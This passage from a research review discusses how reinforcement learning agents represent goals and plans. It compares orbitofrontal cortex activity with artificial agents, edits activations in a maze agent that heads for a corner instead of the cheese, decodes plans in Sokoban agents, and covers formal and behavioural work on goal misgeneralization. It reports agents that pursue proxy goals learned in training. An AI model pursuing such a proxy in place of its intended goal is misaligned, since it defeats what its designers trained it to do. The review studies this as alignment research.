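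This is what the meta-learning network predicts. Changes in OFC connections help the animal learn how to use rewards, but once it has learned how, it can respond to new rewards without further changes to those connections. The experiment blocked only one form of plasticity, so faster changes in connections could still contribute in expert animals. The result also fits Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' finding that manipulating dopamine at the moment of reward did not alter a trained mouse's next choice.

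Silencing had similar effects in mice and networks. When Hattori and colleagues silenced the OFC of expert mice between trials and just before the response, the mice largely stopped using their reward history and relied more on a habitual preference for one side. Silencing 30% of a network's recurrent units just before a choice also reduced its use of history and increased its bias. The mice largely recovered on the following trials. Silencing the OFC for the whole interval between trials should have erased any record of past rewards held only in its activity, so some of that record was probably stored elsewhere.

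These results partly conflict with those of Miller and colleagues, who found that silencing the rat OFC during a choice had no effect. Hattori and colleagues saw an effect even when they silenced the mouse OFC only in the period just before the response. The tasks, species and timing all differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that the OFC's counterpart in an artificial agent is the critic, whereas Hattori and colleagues conclude that the OFC performs at least the role of the actor.

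The networks only partly matched the mice. The networks learned to alternate between sides to exploit the rewards that build up on a neglected side, but the mice did not. With training, the difference in value between left and right became easier to decode in the networks but not in the OFC, although this difference should drive the choice. Signals for the total value of the two sides and for the value of the last choice strengthened in both.

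Hattori and colleagues found these signals by fitting a trial-and-error model to the choices and decoding the model's values. They did not test whether mice or networks inferred which side was currently better. The study is therefore good evidence that slow changes in connections and fast changes in activity coexist in the OFC, but it doesn't show that the fast process tracks a belief about a hidden state.

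### Atari games and the parietal cortex

Two other comparisons found their best matches outside the OFC. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders. The researchers fed the same screens to DQNs that had learned the games independently, used the activity of the networks' four hidden layers to predict the signal in each voxel, and tested the predictions on separate runs of the game.

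The DQN predicted brain activity best in the dorsal visual pathway, the posterior parietal cortex, and motor areas. In all but one participant, it predicted activity better than several alternatives, including a DQN trained on a different game and a network trained to compress the screens without any reward. Its advantage therefore came from more than general image processing.

Representational similarity analysis helped explain the match in Pong. The researchers described each moment by the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity. Distances between moments based on these features correlated 0.06 with distances between the raw screens, but 0.53 and 0.55 with distances in the network's last two hidden layers. The same features also matched activity in visual, parietal and movement areas. In Enduro, activity in parietal areas more closely matched the parts of the network that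 were insensitive to changes in weather and time of day, which are irrelevant to steering.

Moneta and colleagues cite this study as evidence against their own proposal because it found no link between the DQN and the OFC. The whole-brain analysis could have revealed a strong link, but Cross and colleagues did not include the OFC among the 12 regions they compared, and MRI loses signal in parts of it.

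*Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared mice with actor-critic agents. The mice used a joystick to move an object into a reward zone at the center of a small arena. The researchers tried 1,620 agent designs and found that the best performers had many units that tracked value and many that tracked the policy. They then looked for similar neurons in six areas of mouse cortex and found the closest overall resemblance in two areas they group together as the posterior parietal cortex.

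The resemblance was modest for value and stronger for the policy. Of the neurons tuned to the object's position, 22.9% tracked value, compared with 17.9% expected by chance. Of the neurons tuned to both position and movement, 17.4% tracked the policy, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. Silencing the parietal areas reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of normal, while silencing two other areas had no significant effect. But the researchers did not record from the orbitofrontal cortex, so the study can't show that the parietal cortex is a better match than the orbitofrontal cortex.

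### Are these games a fair test?

In the task-state account, the OFC has a special role when the current observation leaves out something that matters, but these tasks leave out very little. In the joystick task, a light shows where the object is. In Pong, the ball and paddles are on the screen, and the DQN's four frames of input show the ball's velocity. Even if the players' OFC tracked facts from further back, the DQN had no memory of those facts and so could not match that activity. One would expect a parietal match in tasks that consist largely of converting what is visible into movement.

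The Atari study is not a clear test of the value account either. A region that represents expected reward should be active when the game is going well, whatever the player does next. Cross and colleagues removed this part of the signal from their analysis of action values by subtracting the average value of all actions from the value of each one. This left only how much better one action is than another, which they found in areas that control movement.

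Bruch and colleagues used a task with a hidden state and an agent with memory, but looked at only one brain region. Cross and colleagues looked at many regions, but their tasks had little hidden state and their agent had no lasting memory. A fair test of Moneta and colleagues' proposal would involve training a recurrent agent on a task such as the odor sequences and comparing it with recordings from both the OFC and the parietal cortex.

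### Why similar geometry does not establish a shared mechanism

Suhaimi and colleagues stress that similar representations do not prove that the brain uses the same algorithm as the agent, so even a clear match with the OFC would leave that question open. A table of distances shows which situations a system separates, but not how it computes the separation. In the two-lever example, a fixed update rule produced nearly the same geometry as Bayesian inference.

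Bruch and colleagues raise the related limitation that rotating every activity pattern in a system by the same amount changes each unit's activity but not the distances between patterns. They added canonical correlation analysis to check for shared factors, but rotation doesn't change its result either, because it finds whichever weighted sums of unit activity agree best. So neither comparing distances nor canonical correlation analysis shows that the units in the two systems do the same job.

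Some of the similarity also comes from the task itself. Any system that solves the odor sequences has to separate N in 2a from N in 2b, whether by remembering the opening odor, counting rewards or keeping a belief. Bruch and colleagues compared the OFC with an agent that solves the task and one that cannot, so their result favors a system with memory over one without, but does not distinguish between kinds of memory.

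Comparing the brain with several agents that perform equally well would be more informative than comparing it with one. DQN and PPO agents can solve the same maze with different representational geometries, so analyzing those geometries can in principle distinguish training objectives even when behavior does not. If OFC activity matched only one of two equally successful agents, the task's demands alone could not explain the match.

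Interventions can narrow the possibilities further if the rival explanations predict different effects. Hattori and colleagues found that silencing impaired both their mice and their networks, but removing active units would impair almost any system that uses them to carry reward history. Their plasticity experiment is a more specific test. If mice updated values by changing OFC connections after every trial, blocking those changes should disrupt even expert mice, but it did not.

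## Goal and plan representations found by editing activations

Researchers have edited activations in the maze-running mouse agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments on goal misgeneralization, and in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the maze agent, with the cheese always in the top right square for the first, somewhere in the top right 2×2 block for the second, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the 5×5 version. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so its input always includes the cheese's position.

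In training, this version of the mouse had to find the cheese within the block, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. It learned to find the cheese, but it still tended to head for the corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 block and the maze had a *decision square*, a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting that it would do so gives a baseline accuracy of 71.4%. A logistic regression on three features of the maze correctly predicted whether the agent reached the cheese in 82.4% of held-out mazes.

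The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Distance to the corner mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others left accuracy near 82%. The group's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others, 2023), illustrates this with one maze where the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner and another where it passed up a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

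The third feature, straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is surprising for an agent trained on discounted reward, which depends on how many steps the mouse takes and not on how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness makes the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two features. When they fitted the same model to 13 of the agents, the other two features lowered the predicted chance of reaching the cheese in all 13, but straight-line distance did so in only nine.

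They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The regression supports the role of context, since a mouse that chose at random would not be predictable. But the regression made only about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the agent samples its moves from the probabilities its network outputs. In some mazes the mouse ended up at neither the cheese nor the corner, so those two goals don't explain all of its behavior.

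### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer turns a picture into a stack of grids called *channels*. The layer computes each channel by sliding one small filter across the whole input, so a high number in the grid usually means the filter's pattern appears at the corresponding place in the maze. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

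If these channels affect behavior only by encoding where the cheese is, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both. When the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were in that second location. Mini and colleagues made both kinds of swap in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

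The second figure should have been zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they carry something else as well. In another measurement, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in activity from a random maze changed the probabilities by 1.26%, and swapping in activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made no clear difference there. The averages include many squares where the cheese hardly affects the best move, such as dead ends, which probably dilutes the effect. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

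The 40% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the most likely action. Two cheese positions can require the same turn at the decision square, so even a perfect swap would score below 100%.

### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then created the signal by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5 at the place corresponding to a chosen square. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked better for squares near the route from the start at the bottom left to the top right corner. Elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

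To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to the chosen square. If the shortest path takes $n$ steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, the *normalized path probability* is

$$P = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

This is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Both edits used a smaller value of +1.0. At a steady 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. The measure is strict, since a single pause or step back counts as a failure.

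Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must contain other, undiscovered circuits that track the cheese. That is plausible, but the edit may also poorly reproduce the effect of real cheese. Real cheese changes many activations in each channel, while the edit changes only one, whose size the researchers chose by trying different values. One could distinguish the two explanations by copying all eleven channels from a run on the same maze with the cheese on the chosen square. If the mouse still went there less reliably than it goes to real cheese, undiscovered circuits would be the better explanation.

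Work on language models shows that an edit can succeed without reproducing the network's natural activity. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied edits that add a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it toward a particular answer. In their two test cases, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change between the two answers, and vectors of the natural size had little effect. Such an edit shows that the model can be pushed toward an answer, but not that it normally reaches that answer the same way.

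Other networks spread the relevant information over many layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model agent that has to reach a goal position. The researchers copied in activations from a run in which either the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but copying all layers always did. From the single-layer tests alone, someone might have concluded that the model doesn't use the goal's position. The all-layer result is not very informative either, because copying every layer replaces almost the whole computation.

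### A possible target

Mini and colleagues also made the mouse lose interest in the cheese. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, $h_{\text{cheese}}$, and with the cheese removed, $h_{\text{none}}$. They then subtracted the difference, which they call the *cheese vector*, at every later step:

$$h' = h - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}})$$

At the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The same vector would not obviously work when the mouse is elsewhere, but in 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. According to the group's blog post, a random vector of similar size made the mouse move incoherently, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

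The results suggest that this edit hides the cheese from the mouse rather than weakening a desire for cheese. A mouse that can't see the cheese won't head for it, whatever its goals are. The edited mouse often behaved exactly like a mouse in a maze without cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the mouse could already see the cheese.

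Channel 55 raises the same problem. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asks why the channel should count as part of a motivation and not just as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reply defines the motivation as whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a location that moves with the cheese, which includes the channel. But an agent that used the cheese as a landmark would need such a channel too, and so would an agent trained to avoid cheese, just as the two lever-pulling agents with opposite rewards needed the same belief. The channel by itself therefore represents only a possible target.

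The mouse went toward the edited square, so the later layers steer it toward locations marked in this channel. A probe could not have shown this. The result is good evidence that the cheese attracts the agent, but it doesn't show that reaching the cheese is the agent's only goal, because the agent leaves the cheese behind in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square.

It is less clear how the agent represents the corner. Mini and colleagues made a *top-right vector* by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get farther into the top right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, even when they subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse any less likely to go there, which it should have done if the vector represented how strongly the agent pursues the corner.

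### Where the directions go wrong

The mouse often fails to reach the cheese even though the middle of its network represents the cheese's location. In a July 2023 follow-up, a researcher looked for the source of the error in the last convolutional layer. He or she compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activity differed. High activity in channel 121 meant the mouse should go up, and high activity in channel 73 meant it should go right.

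At decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of mazes with the cheese in the training region, and the mouse followed it. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33% of the mazes. In the rest, going right led to the top right corner. The final layers responded to the channel in the same way in both sets of mazes, but the channel pointed to the cheese much less often in the second set.

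The researcher also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It is weaker evidence that the channel holds the wrong goal, because removing any upward push would help when the cheese is at the bottom. The network also spreads its directions over many channels, so these two channels cannot explain the behavior alone.

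The two studies suggest that the error arises between the middle of the network and its last convolutional layer. The network represents where the cheese is but, in many mazes, outputs the direction to somewhere else. The studies also show how a label can fail outside training. A probe fitted to the training mazes would read "the cheese is to the right" from channel 73 with almost perfect accuracy, but in the other mazes the channel more often means "the corner is to the right".

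Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined earlier layers of the maze agent. They found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners in the first layer, and to the mouse in somewhat later layers, but none that responded specifically to the cheese. They consider that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in much the same place, or that a channel for the cheese may appear only in deeper layers. The second explanation fits the discovery of channel 55.

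Their second method found information about the cheese much earlier in the network, in the first layer. They grouped positions in the maze by their values on all 64 of that layer's channels, instead of looking at one channel at a time. The groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. No individual channel in the layer showed the cheese, so the information was spread across channels.

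Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse was trying to reach the corner or just had a habit of going up. In a maze without cheese, it went up with a probability of over 80%, which fits either explanation. They therefore built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left, and the mouse went left with a probability of 96%. This suggests that it was heading for a place, unlike the CoinRun actor, which had learned to move in a particular direction.

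The mouse does not seem to treat the corner as an intermediate goal on the way to the cheese. If it did, it should turn toward the cheese after reaching the corner. But when they put the mouse in the corner, its most likely move was down, at about 51%, and the probability of moving left toward the cheese was under 10%. However, each of these tests used only one maze.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the maze agent, researchers found representations of a possible target in the middle of the network and of the next move near the end. In a Sokoban agent, they found a representation of the whole route the agent is going to take. In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The game rewards thinking ahead because boxes can't be pulled, and one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

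In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent with no built-in ability to simulate the game. Its network, a DRC, has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Every layer has 32 channels, each an 8×8 grid that matches the board. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play.

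The agent sees the entire board at every step, so, as in the maze, it has no hidden task state to infer. The hard part is working out what to do. A plan also differs from a task state because it concerns what the agent will do, not what is true of its surroundings.

Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square later in the episode, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe read only the 32 activations at the square itself. The probes did far better than similar probes fitted to the board, so the information came from the agent's own computation. Adding the activations at surrounding squares hardly helped, which means the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

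The decoded directions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few passes, the plan changed to a longer route around the corridor.

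When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans predicted its later behavior more accurately. They also built levels in which an obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. The agent needed more waiting when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but needed three steps of waiting to solve at least half of those with the longest. This would be expected if the agent had to build its plan backward from the far end of the corridor before it could tell that the obvious push was a mistake.

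To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If $g$ is the activity at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for class $k$, such as "step onto this square from the left" or "never", the edit is

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the tests with random directions of about the same size.

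| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, although their success varied enormously. The edit is applied along the short route at every step, so some disturbances are probably enough to make the agent leave it, even if they don't represent anything. The evidence for plans is therefore the difference between the columns, which is very large in the third layer and modest for boxes in the first layer.

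Bush and colleagues built 200 more sealed-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Adding a single arrow to show that the agent would later step into the corridor, or that it would push the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This result is harder to explain by disturbance, because damage to a network can easily make it take a worse route but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. The success depended on the layer, and in the second layer the arrow for the box did no better than a random direction.

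The edits in Sokoban worked much more consistently than Allchin's edits to representations of a hidden automaton state, which had the predicted effect in only some of the policies. The tasks and networks differ too much to say whether this is because the automaton state is hidden.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read plans from another DRC agent without fitting a probe. This agent had trained for 2 billion steps and also saw the whole board. They inspected each of its 96 channels by eye. In 20 of them, a high value at a square meant the agent would push a box from there in a particular direction, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Another 10 did the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. The other 37 mostly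 held the next action or the positions of objects, or had no clear meaning.

They tested the classification by erasing what a channel had stored from the step before, while letting it respond normally to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%. The whole board remained visible throughout, so the agent lost work it had already done rather than facts about its situation. Memory in this network therefore serves a different purpose from memory in a task with hidden states, where the agent has to remember what it can no longer see.

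Some channels represent the near future and others represent the more distant future. When two boxes have to pass through the same square at different times and in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first. A short-term channel then represents the second push.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of 10,000 cases, and editing the agent channels in 53.2%. The agent figure is lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included cases where it was. Editing along the directions of earlier probes worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers think the probes had also picked up channels that merely vary with the plan. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing channels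 that pass the chosen action to the output, so it confirms the labels on those channels but gives little evidence about planning.

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could see how the network builds it by examining the weights between those channels. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights called a *kernel* determines how activity at one square affects its neighbors in the next round. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The first kernels detect the box and the target and activate the "push right" channel at squares 1 and 5. The *plan extension kernels* then copy this activity one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target. After one round the channel is active at squares 1, 2, 4 and 5. The plan is complete after two rounds, whereas working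 forward from the box alone would take four.

Similar kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so plans continue straight where possible. If two routes compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another and only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

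The same kernels also remove bad routes. When a planned route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activity in the path channels. This activity spreads back along the route and weakens it until an alternative can take over. To check this, the researchers found moments when part of a plan had faded next to a square with negative activity, and made that activity positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions.

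They found path channels, extension kernels and the competition between directions in four more networks trained from different starting weights. But their account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. It also covers only one type of network playing one game.

### From a plan to a goal

A decoded plan is better evidence of what an agent is trying to reach than a channel that tracks the cheese, because channel 55 marks the cheese whether or not the mouse is going there. In Sokoban, a decoded route connects a particular box to a particular target, usually before the agent has moved the box. If the plan changes, the decoded route shows the new destination.

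A route's destination doesn't fully specify the agent's goal. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent sees targets as red squares, so a route that ends on one is equally consistent with the goal of pushing boxes onto targets and the goal of pushing boxes onto anything red. The closest thing to a stored goal in this network may be the weights that start a route backward from each target. Identifying that goal would require testing what else causes these weights to start a route.

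One experiment did find a difference between what the training rewarded and what the network selects. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, which favors short routes, and the agent normally takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. The network seems to select whichever route it completes first, or the stronger one if there is a tie. Routes grow at a steady rate, so in ordinary play the first route completed is usually the shortest.

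Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference harmless, but it has the structure of a proxy goal. They also describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence that the agent searches is strong, but there is less direct evidence for their claim that it has learned a measure of how good each plan is. They point out that positive activity spreads from targets and negative activity from obstacles, much as value would, and that routes with stronger activity prevail over weaker ones. However, the activity does not weaken as a route gets longer, whereas value should when each step carries a penalty. An earlier study by Taufeeque and others, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), used a probe to look for the value of each plan and did not find it.

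The agent's critic reads the same final layer as the policy. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, since more active squares mean more remaining steps, each of which carries a penalty. If they are right, adding a detour to the stored plan should lower the value estimate even though the board has not changed.

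## Whether internal readings can reveal a misgeneralized goal

The researchers who edited the maze agent already knew that it sometimes ignored the cheese, because Langosco and colleagues had watched it do so. Internal readings would be more useful if they revealed a wrong goal that nobody had yet seen in an agent's behavior. The main obstacle is that the intended goal and its proxy often coincide throughout training.

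### When the cheese is always in the corner

Suppose the cheese is always in the top right square of the training mazes. One researcher fits a linear probe to predict how many squares to the right of the mouse the cheese is, and another fits a probe to predict the same distance for the top right corner. In a training maze where the cheese is 7 squares to the right of the mouse, both use the label 7. Their labels match in every other training maze too, so both fits use the same data and produce the same weights.

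Adding more mazes with the cheese in the corner won't show whether a probe tracks the cheese or the corner, but moving the cheese will. If the cheese is 2 squares to the right and the corner is 7, a probe that outputs 2 is tracking the cheese and one that outputs 7 is tracking the corner. Value estimates have the same problem. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the corner is ten steps away. With the cheese in the corner, a critic that estimates the value of reaching the cheese and one that estimates the value of reaching the corner both output $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. If the cheese is three steps away instead, the first outputs $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the second still outputs 0.39.

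Even in the new mazes, a probe shows only which locations the network represents, not which one determines the mouse's moves. For example, the maze agent's middle layers still track the cheese when the mouse heads for the corner.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem formally. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions available for training. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if they have the same best policies in every training condition:

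$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal S$$

They call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. It is harmless if the goals also agree everywhere else, but dangerous if they diverge substantially, meaning that in some new condition every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$.

Their lemma is that if training may output any agent that is optimal in all the training conditions, and is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, then it may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its policy is also optimal for $U$ in the training conditions, so training may output it. In the condition where the goals diverge, the agent is still capable but does very badly on $U$.

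The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, not that it is likely. It doesn't account for the fact that real training favors some solutions over others. It also doesn't show that two agents that behave alike in training are alike inside, so it may still be possible to tell them apart by their activations. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work.

The same training procedure can produce agents with different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment in a simpler maze. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most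 navigated well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this difference to images being stored as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. Some agents also had preferences that almost no others shared. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A goal found in one network may therefore be absent from another trained the same way.

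### Measuring preferences from behavior

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues. They used PPO to train 298 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a distractor that had no effect on reward. They then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had trained to reach. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes per agent in each, for a total of more than 8 million episodes.

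Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predict how often the agent reaches object A before object B:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent reaches A first 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near ties. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not be predictable in this way.

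Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred both blue objects and diamonds. Its performance in the second set of mazes didn't reveal the old goal because those mazes contained no blue diamonds. But when the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent valued red more than before and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

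Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called *latent policy gradients*, which predicts preferences from the training history without using the network's internals. The model assigns a value to each color and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Each stage of training adjusts these values until the value of the current goal reaches a fixed target. The table shows a simplified case in which the target is 1, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn.

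| Feature | Value after blue diamond, then red cross | Value after red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first case, the second stage has no effect on blue or diamond, so the old goal keeps its value. In the second case, the red cross starts the second stage worth 0.5 because of its color. Training splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross, so cross ends up with half the value it has in the first case. This simplified agent would prefer a red diamond, worth 1.25, to the red cross it trained on last.

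The full model lets some features become valuable faster than others. It uses 57 parameters in total for all 298 agents, and it predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, or 79% when the comparison ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77% and 72% on the same two measures. A version given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model. The evidence that earlier training matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the order of the stages matters.

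Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the data used to fit the model, but the model's error was only slightly higher for training histories left out of the fit. They used one network design and trained each agent with a single seed. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied so much with the seed, the model may predict the typical result of a training history better than the result for any one agent.

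Tests like these measure what an agent does when two goals call for different actions, which a probe can't do. They don't require a theory of where the network stores its goal. They also test the actor directly, which matters because the critic may have learned a different proxy, as it did in CoinRun.

However, an agent's choice does not show why the agent made it. An agent that reaches a blue diamond may have been looking for one, may have mistaken it for something else, or may have crossed it on the way to another object. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. Behavioral tests also cover only situations that someone has thought of and can safely run.

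Internal readings can help explain an agent's behavior by showing how it represented its situation and where in the network an error arose, as readings from the maze agent's late channels did. Failing to decode something is weaker evidence than decoding it, since a few of Allchin's agents earned high reward with no decodable state.

### A mistaken belief or a different goal

An agent that goes the wrong way may have a different goal, or it may misrepresent where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to separate these explanations in GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose one move at a time toward a goal square. The text showed the whole grid, so no task state was hidden, but the model could still misread the grid.

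The researchers used probes to predict what each square contained, based on activations from just before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe was correct about 76% of the time and a linear probe 39%. The decoded maps were blurry, often with several neighboring squares marked as the goal. Even on 15×15 grids, though, the best single guess for the location of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average. After the model finished reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

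Plans were harder to decode. A decoder that read the activations after reasoning identified the next move 66% of the time. Predicting all of the first five moves worked best from activations before reasoning, and succeeded in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because a route often continues in the same direction for several steps.

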